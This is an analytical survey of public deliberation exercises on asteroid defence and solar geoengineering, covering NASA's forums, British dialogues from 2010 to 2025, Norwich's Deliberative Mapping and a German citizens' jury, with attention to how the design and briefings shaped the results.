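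The extra time before the possible impact explains the low nuclear vote in the last row better than the low chance of impact, which is the reason Tomblin and colleagues give. In the longer-range scenarios, many participants wanted to study the asteroid further or wait for new technology. The low chance of impact cannot be the reason, because the same people had given nuclear weapons 70 per cent support at the same odds when the asteroid was 20 years away.

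The high nuclear vote surprised the organisers. Some participants had no qualms ("Nuke it!"), and a few refused nuclear weapons even against a planet-killer. Many others avoided them for the small asteroid and accepted them for the large one only as a last resort. They worried that a rocket might fail at launch with a bomb on board, that the fragments might still hit the Earth, and that nuclear powers would not agree on who should act. In their written reasons on the four-year scenarios, participants raised 28 kinds of concern, 18 of which the briefing cards had not listed. But the packet had also told them that a nuclear blast might be the only effective defence against the largest asteroids, so anyone who believed this had little choice but to accept nuclear weapons in those cases.

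The briefing probably also steered the vote on impactors, though less helpfully. The packet warned that if astronomers found an asteroid tomorrow, building an impactor and deflecting the asteroid might take 20 years. The card on the table mentioned only that an impactor needed at least one year's warning. Two-thirds of participants then chose an impactor against an asteroid four years away.

Tomblin and colleagues found that participants used probabilities loosely, and they quote two participants as examples of misunderstanding. One mistakenly thought that a lower chance of impact made the chosen strategy more certain. The other correctly reasoned that since no method was sure to work, combining three would raise the chance of success. If an impactor and a bomb each fail 30% of the time, independently of each other, both fail only 9% of the time.

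Participants also changed their minds about who should be in charge. In the first session, where they could choose more than one option, 61 per cent accepted a partnership led by the United States and 57 per cent an international consortium that included NASA. When faced with specific impact scenarios, they moved towards the consortium, which got between 62 and 76 per cent, and support for private industry fell from 35 per cent to 10 per cent for the four-year asteroid. Nuclear weapons seem to be the reason, as 26 of the 27 written comments on governance concerned them.

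### What NASA did with the results

NASA's most immediate use for the forums was in planning a mission, and had little to do with catastrophe. The agency planned to bring asteroid material into orbit around the Moon, where astronauts could visit it, and had to choose between capturing a whole small asteroid in a bag and taking a boulder from a larger one. Participants preferred the boulder option by 76 per cent to 24 per cent. According to ECAST (2015), NASA managers saw the preliminary results before deciding, and chose the boulder option in early 2015.

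Tomblin and colleagues did not investigate whether the vote influenced the decision, and there is some reason to doubt that it did. The background material, which NASA had reviewed, described the boulder option as better for planetary defence, and one participant complained that NASA wanted people to choose it. NASA cancelled the mission in 2017, before launch. Farooque and Kessler (2023) nonetheless describe the exercise as pioneering in *How Would You Defend the Planet*, and CSPO's *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA's Asteroid Initiative* lists a 2018 item on the exercise's influence on NASA's planetary defence office. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the method, since Farooque helped to run the forums and Kessler worked for NASA.

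### Research on cooling the planet

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private American funder of science, paid for the forums on solar geoengineering. Researchers in Britain had already held public dialogues on the subject, but few of these had covered who should control the research. *Cooling a Warming Planet* (Kaplan, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) reports that 88 people took part in Phoenix and 83 in Boston, at 26 tables. The organisers recruited as they had for NASA, with the same bias towards educated people. Nobody without a high-school diploma came, and in Boston four in ten participants had a graduate or professional degree.

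The questions were only about research, and participants first considered six methods of cooling. All 26 groups wanted research on cool infrastructure, such as reflective roofs, and nearly nine in ten wanted research on thickening sea ice. Only 15 per cent chose stratospheric aerosol injection, or spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere, although it is the method scientists discuss most. The groups explained that they preferred methods that reflected sunlight without adding chemicals to the air.

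Participants then chose how far the research should go, from none to a large national programme. Groups at fifteen tables wanted only computer models, laboratory work and small field trials. One group picked the "no research" card but added models and small trials. Individually, 12 per cent of participants supported no research, but the groups' joint plans hardly reflected this view.

The vote on funding was as follows. The last column combines people who supported a funder "very much" and "somewhat".

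| Funder | Tables choosing it (of 26) | Individuals in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 20 | 89% |
| Philanthropies | 18 | 86% |
| Civilian federal government | 14 | 71% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 9 | 72% |
| Corporations | 5 | 51% |
| Military | 4 | 40% |

Participants trusted universities to seek knowledge and philanthropies to mean well. They suspected that companies would distort or drop the research for profit, and that the military would turn the technology into a weapon or set other countries against it. Many thought the federal government had the money but distrusted its politics.

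Some of this rests on wrong information. Kaplan and colleagues concede that their materials may have overstated what universities can spend, because they gave Arizona State University's total research budget, and much of such a budget is outside grants for particular projects. An observer at one table noted that members never quite understood how little formal accountability philanthropies and non-governmental organisations have to the public. Participants stressed openness more than any other condition, and a panel that demands public accountability but gives the budget to private foundations has probably misunderstood how accountable those foundations are.

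They agreed less on oversight. An independent advisory committee was the most popular choice in both cities. At least half of the Boston tables also wanted a role for the federal government, for international negotiation and for researchers governing themselves, while the Phoenix tables agreed on little else. Tables that favoured small trials often saw no need for international talks.

About three-quarters of participants attached conditions to their support. The most common condition was accurate and reliable data, followed by proper governance and by doing modeling and laboratory work before outdoor research. Some insisted that research must not become an excuse for failing to cut emissions. One participant compared solar geoengineering to a second prescription that treats the side effects of the first without treating the illness.

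### A catastrophe that was not on the cards

The gravest danger of solar geoengineering may be stopping it suddenly. The particles that cool the planet fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a programme has to keep replacing them. If a war or political collapse ended the programme after several decades, and greenhouse gases had kept building up, the warming that the particles had held back would arrive within a decade or so, far too fast for many farms and ecosystems to adapt. Researchers call this termination shock. Nobody can say how likely it is, and in a stable world governments could phase a programme out slowly.

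The forums produced no evidence on how lay people weigh the danger of a sudden stop. The last session presented six possible futures: severe sea-level rise, mild warming, cheap solar power, cheap aerosol injection, a Chinese announcement of research, and an international call for a moratorium. None involved a sudden stop. The organisers sorted participants' reasons into themes, and none of these mentions one either. The closest theme, reversibility, covers eight statements about whether researchers could undo an experiment's effects. Keeping trials small and reversible would reduce many unknown dangers, including this one, but the participants who preferred such trials were mostly thinking about the trials themselves.

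The six futures made little difference. Thirteen of the 23 tables that replied suggested some change to their research plan, but none included it in the final version. Kaplan and colleagues suspect that people were tired and did not want to reopen a compromise they had worked hard to reach. The asteroid scenarios, by contrast, had shifted some votes by 30 points or more. Those scenarios came in the morning, each gave a definite size, date and probability, and participants answered on individual ballots. The asteroid session is the better model for studying how lay people respond to a changing risk.

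### Natural danger and human intervention

Participants seemed bolder about asteroids than about geoengineering. Against asteroids, they chose the most ambitious telescope and, if the threat was large enough, nuclear weapons. Several wrote that no expense should be spared. On geoengineering, they wanted small steps that would be easy to reverse. One explanation is that people judge harm from their own intervention more severely than harm from nature. People would be to blame for a botched attempt to cool the planet, but not for an asteroid.

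Another reading fits the evidence at least as well, which is that participants in both cases preferred the gentler tool as long as they thought it would work. They liked impactors partly because impactors seemed safer and less political than bombs, but they accepted bombs for larger asteroids. The asteroid scenarios gave them an emergency with a date, whereas the geoengineering forum asked about early research, where caution carries little risk. According to CSPO's methods appendix, the organisers also deliberately avoided presenting geoengineering as the answer to a climate emergency. For a fairer comparison, they could have described a climate disaster as definite as the planet-killer asteroid, with a date and a probability, and some participants might well have accepted aerosols in that case.

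### Who wrote the options

The objection that experts chose what the public could rank in the homeland security workshops also applies to these forums. The organisers of the NASA forums settled the questions with NASA's programme managers, without help from lay people, and took the goals as given. Congress had already ordered the search for asteroids, so participants discussed how to search. Tomblin and colleagues lost a month when NASA changed its timetable. They say the extra time would have let them test the materials on focus groups and clear up some of the confusion.

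In 2018, before holding any expert workshop on solar geoengineering, the organisers asked focus groups of 14 people in Phoenix and 17 in Washington what worried them about it. Nearly half of the concerns were about governance, such as who would pay and who would have influence, and almost a third were about uncertainty. The Washington group also raised "messing with nature", and the organisers added such concerns to the forum materials. Twenty-one outside experts from universities, government, charities and foundations then helped design the questions. Friends of the Earth and ETC Group, two campaign groups critical of geoengineering, could not send anyone and did not comment on the design.

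The focus groups and the poor showing of the experts' most discussed method both make it harder to claim that the forums only returned the experts' own opinions. The focus groups also complicate the best-known result, Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that the public prefers methods that seem natural. The organisers had reminded participants of the worry about interfering with nature. The worry is genuine, since the focus groups had raised it unprompted, but "messing with nature" made up only 4 per cent of their concerns, so it is unclear how widespread the worry would have been without the reminder.

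Both exercises also let participants add their own ideas. Participants could alter the research plans at their tables, and the asteroid ballots had a line for other ideas, which between 5 and 25 per cent of voters used. They proposed lasers, solar sails and, in one case, global guided meditation. A blank line works much better for collecting remedies, which most people can think of, than for collecting dangers as obscure as termination shock, which someone must first explain to participants.

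## Britain's public dialogues on solar geoengineering, 2010 to 2026

British organisers have told lay panels since 2010 that suddenly stopping solar geoengineering could be dangerous, a risk left out of the scenarios used in the American forums of 2018. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), Britain's leading public funder of environmental science, commissioned a public dialogue on geoengineering in 2010 and another in 2025. Between the two, researchers held workshops on SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a project that included plans to test some of the equipment outdoors.

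### Nine methods in 2010

Recruiters approached people face to face in Birmingham, Cardiff and St Austell, a town in Cornwall, and filled quotas for age, sex, ethnicity, social grade and other characteristics. Ipsos, the polling company that led the work, reported in *Experiment Earth?* (2010) that 85 participants met locally for two full days a week apart, and about a third of them met for a further day in Southampton. Participants received £50 to £125 a day. Among them, 87 per cent were concerned about climate change, compared with 71 per cent in a national survey that year, probably because people with no interest in the subject were less likely to come.

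Seventeen scientists and other specialists attended at least one event, often sitting at the tables with participants. Five more gave their views on film, including a journalist, an international lawyer and an adviser from a Catholic aid charity.

Geoengineering here included removing carbon dioxide from the air as well as reflecting sunlight. On the first day, participants received lists of advantages and disadvantages for nine methods. On the second day, they discussed ethics and worked through imagined futures for four of the methods. On the third day, scientists presented possible research projects, because participants had tended to argue about deployment without discussing research. The table gives the percentage who supported each method after each of the first two days.

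| Method | Aim | After day one | After day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting forests | Remove carbon dioxide | 93 | 91 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from air with machines | Remove carbon dioxide | 61 | 82 |
| Biochar (burying charcoal made from plants) | Remove carbon dioxide | 66 | 78 |
| Whitening clouds with sea water | Reflect sunlight | 40 | 41 |
| Sulphate particles in the stratosphere | Reflect sunlight | 21 | 28 |
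| Fertilising the ocean with iron | Remove carbon dioxide | 31 | 18 |
| White roofs | Reflect sunlight | 29 | 17 |
| Adding lime to the ocean | Remove carbon dioxide | 23 | 13 |
| Mirrors in space | Reflect sunlight | 13 | 13 |

Only about 82 people answered, and only the rise for air capture was statistically significant. Ipsos did not ask the scientists to vote, so the figures cannot show whether they disagreed with the public. Researchers in Norwich later made that comparison by having panels and specialists score the options.

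Many participants objected that reflecting sunlight would hide warming without treating its cause. Some of them kept mistakenly expecting the methods to remove carbon dioxide. But the objection also has a valid basis, because carbon dioxide would keep making the oceans more acidic no matter how much sunlight people reflected.

The votes also depended on the briefing. The organisers described the global effect of white roofs as insignificant, and support fell to 17 per cent. By contrast, every table in Boston and Phoenix wanted research on a category that included reflective roofs. Participants became less hostile to the ocean methods on the third day, which they spent with ocean scientists at the National Oceanography Centre, and Ipsos suspects that the surroundings influenced them.

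Participants judged most methods by how natural they seemed. Sulphate particles seemed less risky to them once they learned that volcanoes release the same substance. Participants also thought it worse to change the climate on purpose than by accident. When a scientist described burning coal and oil as a geoengineering experiment, a participant replied that it had been a necessity. Ipsos compares this attitude to the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which most people would divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of five, but would not push somebody in front of it to save the five. The participants were troubled by the intention, which is a narrower concern than whether a disaster is natural or human-made, because industrial warming is human-made too.

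By the end they cautiously supported research, but most stopped short of recommending large field trials of any method.

### The SPICE balloon

NERC used the dialogue's early findings before Ipsos had finished collecting the rest. In March 2010 it helped pay for a five-day workshop where scientists heard those findings and devised geoengineering projects. Ipsos reports that, as a direct result, both projects that won funding included public engagement. One was SPICE, whose engineers wanted to tether a balloon about a kilometre up and pump water to it through a pipe. Similar equipment might one day carry particles to the stratosphere. Researchers on the other project ran the public workshops about the balloon test.

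Almost all participants in those workshops were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with using stratospheric aerosols, the technology it might lead to. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) reports that participants in NERC's later dialogue would not endorse deployment without strong international governance and control. Like the participants in 2010, they were uneasy because the particles would not address the cause of climate change.

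A person can consistently accept the SPICE test and dislike its purpose. A little water sprayed from a balloon could hardly harm anyone, and people can learn from an experiment and then decide against the technology. An opponent could answer that the test's only use was to bring aerosol deployment closer, so anyone who approves it must trust somebody to stop before deployment. Participants in the 2010 dialogue had raised the same slippery-slope worry. The test never went ahead, even though the public participants had accepted it.

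### Four workshops in 2025

By the time of the second dialogue, NERC had committed £10.5 million to four projects that use only computer models and historical data. A separate government body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had a £56.8 million programme with 22 research teams, and the programme allowed small outdoor experiments.

The Sortition Foundation, an organisation that selects panels by lottery, recruited for a panel of 56, and 52 people completed the process. It balanced the panel by age, sex, ethnicity, education, region and attitudes to climate change, with some extra places for young adults and religious believers. The foundation drew from people who had volunteered for its earlier panels and not been chosen, so the group was probably keener than most of the public on this kind of exercise. Two participants thought that aircraft trails were evidence of secret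 geoengineering.

Between 9 September and 16 October 2025, participants attended three three-hour online evening sessions and a five-hour in-person session in Glasgow, Chester, Exeter or Peterborough. They also spent up to three hours on a website reviewing the talks and posting comments. Hopkins Van Mil, the research firm that ran the dialogue, reports a total of more than 17 hours. Each participant received £325.

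Nineteen specialists gave evidence, including the leaders of all four NERC projects and a scientist from ARIA. Some of the 19 publicly opposed research on solar geoengineering, according to *Broad support for SRM research within bounds, report finds* (Noble, 2026), an article for a Cambridge centre that does such research and supplied speakers. One of the NERC project leaders also sat on the oversight group, whose job included making sure that the evidence covered a range of views. Some participants said that hearing from scientists who worked on the methods had won them over, though the scientists' involvement does not mean that the briefing was wrong.

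Most participants had never heard of solar geoengineering, and some at first took it for science fiction. By the end, nearly all supported computer modelling, but they disagreed about outdoor experiments. Some wanted small, controlled trials because models simplify the world, while others feared that a trial might disturb the climate and make things worse. Most were much warier of large experiments and of deployment, though only a few ruled deployment out. Many thought it might be needed as a last resort.

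Hopkins Van Mil gives no vote totals, so it is unclear how evenly the group split over outdoor trials. It uses "many" or "most" when all or almost all participants agreed and "some" when a reasonable number did, and it reports "some" on each side of this question. UKRI's *Public dialogue explores solar radiation modification research*, an announcement by NERC's parent body, reports that "many" urged caution, which suggests broader reluctance.

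The organisers concentrated on NERC's computer models, which pose little risk of harm to anyone. Hopkins Van Mil acknowledges that the dialogue did not explore outdoor experiments in depth, and recommends another dialogue on them. The gap matters because ARIA was already funding research that could include such experiments.

### The six principles

At the in-person workshops participants wrote principles for research, some of which they also applied to deployment. Hopkins Van Mil merged the four sets into one, and participants reviewed the result at the last session:

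- **Do no harm to people or the environment.** Research should be safe now and in the long term.
- **Do not distract from reducing greenhouse gas emissions.**
- **Global collaboration, equity and governance.** An international body should oversee research and give every country a voice.
- **Public information and engagement.** People should learn about the research and have a part in decisions.
- **Prioritise the public good and future generations.** The needs of all nations should come before the interests of a few.
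- **Transparency, integrity and accountability.** Researchers should disclose their funders and publish unfavourable results.

Participants could not agree on a seventh principle, a ban on research for profit. Some expected companies to cut corners, while others thought a ban was unrealistic and preferred regulation. One participant doubted that philanthropists gave large sums without wanting a particular outcome. This suspicion was much less common in Boston and Phoenix.

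Participants considered all six principles important and did not rank them, which leaves the hardest cases unresolved. Cooling the whole planet would change rainfall, probably harming some regions. A strict rule against harm would therefore forbid the emergency use that many participants wanted to keep available. Some of them doubted that anyone could deploy aerosols without harmful consequences. In Exeter, one participant asked whether the standard had to be no risk, or whether people might accept 95 or 90 per cent. Others wanted to compare the risks of using the technology with the risks of letting the planet warm. The six principles don't set a threshold for acceptable risk or explain how to compare these risks.

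Some participants thought a global governance framework was essential before any full-scale test, but several doubted that 193 countries could agree on one. If they are right, requiring a framework amounts to a ban, although only a few participants said they wanted a ban.

### Stopping suddenly

In 2010 the organisers listed as an advantage of sulphate particles that they could be turned off within one or two years. They listed as a disadvantage that the world could heat up very quickly after a sudden stop. Both points were accurate. Participants who came to favour sulphates mentioned that the method was easy to switch off, while others preferred removing carbon dioxide, partly because it avoided the problem of stopping. When participants ranked questions for scientists, side effects and termination came just behind the overall effect on the climate.

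"Reversible" can describe either the spraying or its consequences. Governments could stop spraying at any time, but the more warming the particles had been offsetting, the more would follow. Stopping after a short trial would cause almost no warming. The participants' rule that research should advance in small, reversible steps therefore works well for early experiments but offers little protection from termination shock once a large programme has run for decades.

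Participants also worried about cooling the planet too much. One in Cornwall asked what would happen if a volcano erupted while the particles were in place. A large eruption would add its own cooling to the programme's.

The 2025 organisers defined termination shock in the glossary they gave participants. Some participants became particularly worried about it and wanted researchers to work out an exit strategy. One feared that the world would come to rely on solar geoengineering and be unable to stop without "the entire system collapsing". Lay people evidently can take an interest in this danger once somebody explains it. However, none of the six principles requires an exit strategy, so only the general rule against harm covers the subject.

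### War and future generations

Participants in 2010 connected war mainly with space mirrors, asking what would happen if a rogue state used them as weapons. The organisers had already listed that fear among the disadvantages. In 2025, participants in all four locations agreed that hostile use of solar geoengineering was a real threat. One said their son in the Royal Marines was 100 per cent sure it would happen. Participants imagined a country ruining another's crops or causing storms, and some recalled American attempts to make rain during the Vietnam War.

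A specialist told participants that solar geoengineering was fairly unlikely to be used as a weapon, since there are more efficient ways to cause destruction. One participant accepted this but still wanted global rules to prevent it. Another, in Peterborough, asked whether anyone had analysed how likely each state was to deploy the technology, drawing a comparison with nuclear weapons. Aerosols would make a poor weapon because they spread around the globe. It is more plausible that war would start because a country suffering a drought blamed it on someone else's cooling programme. Participants raised a related concern, that powerful countries would act alone and leave poorer ones to bear the harm.

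Both groups cared about future generations, but mostly about the next one or two. In 2010 the organisers supplied "impact on future generations" as a criterion for judging the methods, and participants held that the longer an effect might last, the less right anyone had to cause it. In 2025 the participants themselves chose the interests of future generations as a principle, and much of what they proposed, such as school lessons and a youth forum, concerned young people already alive. A father of two observed that his sons would be in their late seventies in 2100, 75 years away, whereas Ord's argument for preventing extinction relies on hundreds of millions of years. The organisers did not ask either group about extinction, so their concern for the young is not evidence for or against giving weight to people in the very distant future.

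### Trust in place of probability

The lists that participants received in 2010 gave no probabilities for drought, ozone damage or a sudden stop to geoengineering. Participants did hear that scientists were 90 per cent certain that human activity had caused recent warming, and a few said they would have guessed 50 per cent. Many struggled with ranges and scenarios, and one in Cardiff asked for a single set of figures. Ipsos attributes this to a general difficulty in relating statistical risks to real choices. A simpler explanation may be that nobody had figures to give them for the most serious dangers.

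Participants in both dialogues therefore asked who would be in charge, whether they could stop, and who would pay compensation if something went wrong. These questions are sensible when the odds are unknown, since good control limits the damage at any probability, but they help less in choosing between two dangers. Someone who distrusts governments has reason to oppose aerosols and equally good reason to doubt that governments will cut emissions, and cannot tell from distrust alone which failure would do more harm.

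The two groups differed most over who should decide. In 2010 participants were content to leave decisions to experts, and many ranked public acceptability as the least important question for scientists. In 2025 they suggested referendums on the larger decisions and a standing panel of citizens to follow the research. They also described a collapse of trust in government and between countries, which may explain the change. But the 2025 participants were drawn from people who had already volunteered for panels. Hopkins Van Mil also recommends four further kinds of public deliberation, and running such events is its business.

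### The evaluation and NERC's response

The 2010 dialogue had an independent evaluation by Orr, Twigger-Ross and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of ‘Experiment Earth?’ Public Dialogue on Geoengineering*, who watched meetings and events and later interviewed 16 participants and ten of the scientists, organisers and advisers. They judged that the dialogue had met its objectives and praised the facilitation and the timing. Their main criticisms were these:

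- The organisers could have explained the objectives more clearly. Some participants believed that they were supposed to pick the best technology, and felt unqualified to do so.
- On the first and third days, the amount of information left too little time for participants to talk to one another.
- The scientists' role was unclear. Organisers sometimes presented them as experts on everything, and two members of the steering group who thought they had come to observe ended up answering questions.

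Orr and colleagues also found doubts about whether the dialogue would influence research decisions in the longer term. Some members of the steering group thought it had given researchers the go-ahead, while others thought it was too small to do so. At the second event, some participants had already asked whether NERC would cite their views in support of technologies they opposed.

The evaluators advised asking members of the public to use their own expertise rather than expecting them to become scientists. The 2025 dialogue fits that advice better, because participants wrote principles and did not have to score nine technologies. It is less clear that participants had more influence. NERC had chosen its four modelling projects before they met, so participants could affect how the money was spent but not whether to spend it.

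In the foreword to the 2026 report, NERC promises to develop a framework for research on solar geoengineering with its grant holders, the government and ARIA, and to fund work on participants' concerns, including unintended consequences. UKRI adds that NERC will act with partners on the dialogue's key recommendations. Neither gives a timetable. Hopkins Van Mil recommends that funders make "do no harm" a criterion when they assess grant applications, but NERC does not commit to this in the foreword.

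## Lay panels set beside specialists and survey respondents on geoengineering

In 2012, researchers in Norwich had 12 members of the public and 12 specialists score the same responses to climate change, including stratospheric aerosols, by the same procedure. The British public dialogue of 2010 had not compared the public with specialists. In 2018, a German team compared a citizens' jury with people who had only answered a questionnaire.

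### How Deliberative Mapping works

In the Norwich procedure, called Deliberative Mapping, lay people and specialists separately score a list of options against criteria they choose themselves. Researchers had earlier used it on organ transplants and radioactive waste. Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan (2014) write in *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* that they chose it because most expert assessments of geoengineering had left out ordinary climate policy. Those assessments had also relied mostly on technical criteria, on which stratospheric aerosols tended to do well because they seemed fast, feasible and cheap.

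The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers set seven core options for everyone to judge. Participants could add others, and the citizens added tree-planting and nuclear fusion.
2. Participants chose their criteria. The citizens produced 32 and the specialists 61, mostly under the same headings, such as effectiveness, feasibility, cost and ethics. Only the citizens made safety a heading of its own.
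3. Each participant scored the options against each criterion, on both pessimistic and optimistic assumptions.
4. Each participant gave the criteria weights, which the citizens did by sharing out 20 sticky dots. As in the American hazard rankings, multiplying scores by weights and adding up gives each option's total.

The specialists did all this in private interviews. The citizens met for a day to discuss the options and choose criteria. They met again several weeks later to question specialists and then score the options. Men and women worked in separate groups because earlier research had found that they judged risks differently.

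The joint workshop was the weakest part of the design. Citizens were supposed to question specialists in small groups, but only two of the 12 specialists came, a volcanologist and the manager of a conservation charity. One of the researchers summarised the views of the other ten. Bellamy (2013) reports in *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal* that both attendees had given arguments in favour of geoengineering research when he recruited them. The two specialists who had given only arguments against it were absent, so the citizens heard their arguments second-hand.

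Bellamy and his colleagues recruited the citizens from a county council's online consultation scheme, using a survey that mentioned only "global environmental challenges". They chose people who varied in age, class and opinion, including one man who thought climate change was mainly natural. Thirteen came to the first meeting, but one fell ill and missed the scoring. A thirteenth specialist, from a company with an interest in brightening clouds, walked out of the first interview, objecting that politicians would treat the scores as facts.

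### From scores to ranks

For example, the volcanologist scored each option from 0 (bad) to 10 (good) on six criteria. The volcanologist said that safety and effectiveness should decide the matter and that cost should count for little. The scores below are the volcanologist's own for stratospheric aerosols, but the weights are illustrative figures chosen to fit those priorities.

| Criterion | Illustrative weight | Pessimistic score | Optimistic score |
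|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30% | 2 | 4 |
| Effectiveness | 30% | 7 | 8 |
| Public acceptability | 15% | 1 | 3 |
| Time needed to develop it | 10% | 4 | 6 |
| Speed of the climate's response | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| Cost | 5% | 8 | 10 |

Multiplying and adding gives the two totals:

- Pessimistic: 0.6 + 2.1 + 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 4.55
- Optimistic: 1.2 + 2.4 + 0.45 + 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 6.15

The same weights, applied to the volcanologist's scores for the other core options, give:

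| Option | Pessimistic total | Optimistic total |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore wind | 5.65 | 7.40 |
| Voluntary low-carbon living | 4.50 | 6.65 |
| Biochar | 4.30 | 6.45 |
| Stratospheric aerosols | 4.55 | 6.15 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from air | 3.35 | 5.85 |
| A new carbon market | 3.10 | 5.30 |
| Business as usual | 1.75 | 3.35 |

Aerosols rank second if every option turns out as badly as the volcanologist feared, and fourth if every option turns out as well as the volcanologist hoped. If aerosols disappoint while the alternatives succeed, their pessimistic score of 4.55 puts them sixth, ahead of only business as usual. If aerosols succeed while the alternatives disappoint, their optimistic score of 6.15 puts them first. One well-informed person's judgment is therefore compatible with almost any rank, which a single score would not have shown.

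Citizens made less use of the two scores. Half of them gave a range at least sometimes, but only two did so often. Others marked the middle of the line when unsure, which looks the same as a confident "moderate". The rankings therefore appear more certain than the citizens were.

The formula is also weak when an option might cause a disaster, because high scores for speed and cost can offset a low score for safety. Someone who fears a catastrophe may reject that trade however high the other scores are. The specialists could avoid this problem by ruling out an option on principle. Four of the 12 ruled out aerosols and five ruled out business as usual. The citizens had no such step, so the scores cannot show whether any of them wanted a ban.

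### Where citizens and specialists agreed

The two groups agreed on the best and worst options. The table gives the order of the seven core options, based on Bellamy's account of the results.

| Option | Men | Women | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary low-carbon living | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Offshore wind | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Biochar | 3 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
| A new carbon market | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Capturing carbon dioxide from air | 6 | 4 | 4 or 5 |
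| Stratospheric aerosols | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Business as usual | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Bellamy and colleagues call this agreement remarkable because they had designed the exercise to bring out differences. It is less surprising at the top and bottom of the list, because wind farms are familiar and few people would defend doing nothing more about climate change. The industry specialists were an exception, ranking air capture first and aerosols last. The women may have ranked the carbon market low partly because of a misunderstanding, as some of them seem to have thought that countries might go to war over carbon credits.

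Citizens and specialists ranked aerosols similarly but disagreed about whether they would work. Citizens scored them highly for effectiveness, and few doubted that the particles would cool the planet. Specialists scored them poorly, though some of their measures of effectiveness, such as reducing greenhouse gases, were ones that no method of reflecting sunlight could meet. Citizens marked aerosols down over safety, fairness, public hostility and possible damage to the environment. One man reasoned that since nobody knew what the particles would do to the weather, it was wiser to assume problems. Another worried that the world would be back where it started if the injections stopped, which is part of the idea of termination shock.

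The citizens used dots to weight the criteria. They gave effectiveness the most weight and social and ethical criteria the least, and three gave social criteria no weight. Their low opinion of aerosols therefore did not depend on putting ethics first, although lay panels are often expected to supply the ethics that experts leave out. They did raise ethical objections, such as whether anyone could fairly impose aerosols on people who did not know about them. Citizens in earlier Deliberative Mapping exercises had weighted social and ethical criteria much more heavily, so the low weights may be peculiar to this group or subject.

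### Ordinary climate policy on the list

Adding wind farms and low-carbon living changed the question from which geoengineering method is best to whether geoengineering is better than cutting emissions. That change does not explain why aerosols did badly against the other geoengineering methods. Of the three on the core list, aerosols came last with the women and the specialists, and second with the men.

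The comparison with emission cuts is harder to interpret. Voluntary low-carbon living is cheap and safe, but it would not cool the climate unless very large numbers of people took it up. Citizens recognised this and still gave the option their highest score for effectiveness. Bellamy reports in his thesis that specialists scored it very poorly on that criterion, but he and his colleagues report in a later article that the two groups agreed. If the thesis is right, specialists ranked the option first overall despite seriously doubting that it would work.

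A ranking also treats the options as alternatives, when a government could cut emissions and keep aerosols in reserve. One of the women noticed this and proposed another exercise, in which each citizen divided ten "eggs" among the six options other than business as usual. Everybody put eggs on low-carbon living and wind. Nine of the 12 included some kind of geoengineering, and five included aerosols. Bellamy warns against drawing strong conclusions from a task that he and the citizens improvised at the end of a long day. Still, the result usefully corrects the ranking, because it shows that the citizens ranked aerosols fifth out of seven even though not all of them wanted to give up on them.

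Both groups also preferred aerosols to business as usual. This comparison would matter most if emission cuts failed, but the exercise did not include such a future. Two of the men thought the public would accept aerosols only once the outlook became much worse.

### A German jury and a German survey

Merk, Klaus and colleagues (2019), in *Public perceptions of climate engineering*, compared opinions of stratospheric aerosols and of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage among people who knew different amounts about them. The second technology involves growing crops that absorb carbon dioxide, using them to generate energy and burying the carbon dioxide this releases.

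The researchers recruited three groups:

- An online panel that matched German internet users by age, sex and state. Of these, 265 read a short description of aerosols and 258 read one of bioenergy, each with its risks and benefits.
- A sample of 399 people who answered advertisements on Facebook. They read about aerosols and then read an invented statement for or against them, attributed to a politician, a scientist or a citizens' jury.
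- A citizens' jury that met over three weekends between January and March 2018. The organisers telephoned random numbers to find volunteers. Twenty-five people started and 17 finished.

The jurors heard scientists from several disciplines explain climate change, the two technologies, and the ethical arguments on each side. They questioned the speakers, talked in small groups and wrote a report. No German authority was considering geoengineering, so the jurors addressed their report to three prominent scientists.

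Jurors were clearly more opposed than the online panel to aerosol research and use, and agreed more strongly that nobody should ever use aerosols, however bad climate change became. Merk and colleagues found no difference between the jury and the panel on any of the three questions about bioenergy.

In their report, the German jurors rejected aerosols except as a last resort in a climate emergency. Even then, they wanted use to be limited in scale and accompanied by rigorous emission cuts. Many of the British participants in 2025 also wanted to keep aerosols for an emergency. The German jurors also had doubts about bioenergy, fearing that huge plantations would destroy wildlife and compete with food crops. They wanted regional plants, no fertiliser and no storage under inhabited land. They preferred biochar, but overestimated how much carbon it could remove.

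### Deliberation or self-selection

The jurors may have turned against aerosols because they learned and argued about them, or they may have been unusual people to begin with. They were 59 years old on average, compared with 45 in the online panel, and had volunteered to give up three weekends. They were also more likely to have heard of aerosol injection, since 57 per cent never had, compared with 83 per cent of the panel. Eight people dropped out, and their opinions might have differed from those of the 17 who stayed. The organisers first asked the jurors for their views at the end of the opening weekend, after the scientists had spoken, so nobody can say how far the talks had already changed those views.

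Each member of the online panel also read about only one technology, whereas jurors spent three weekends considering both. Merk and colleagues noticed that the threat of aerosols made jurors keener on removing carbon dioxide and cutting emissions. An option that seems tolerable by itself may seem reckless beside a milder one, so the comparison could have lowered the jury's opinion of aerosols even if learning more had no effect.

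Many survey respondents also had no opinion on using aerosols. When asked whether they would accept the use of aerosols, 31 per cent of those who had read about them chose "don't know", but under 5 per cent did so when asked about research. The comparison with the jury evidently leaves out the undecided, since one of the survey averages is based on only 182 answers. The Facebook survey had no "don't know" option, and far more people there gave a rating near the middle of the scale. Those people were also the least certain of their answers. A middling acceptance score can therefore mean lukewarm support or no view at all.

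The Facebook respondents became more certain after reading someone else's opinion, and it made no difference whether the opinion was attributed to a politician, a scientist or a citizens' jury. This is mildly discouraging for sponsors who hope a jury's verdict will help the wider public decide. But the test used invented statements and measured how sure people felt, and a real jury's reasons might have more influence.

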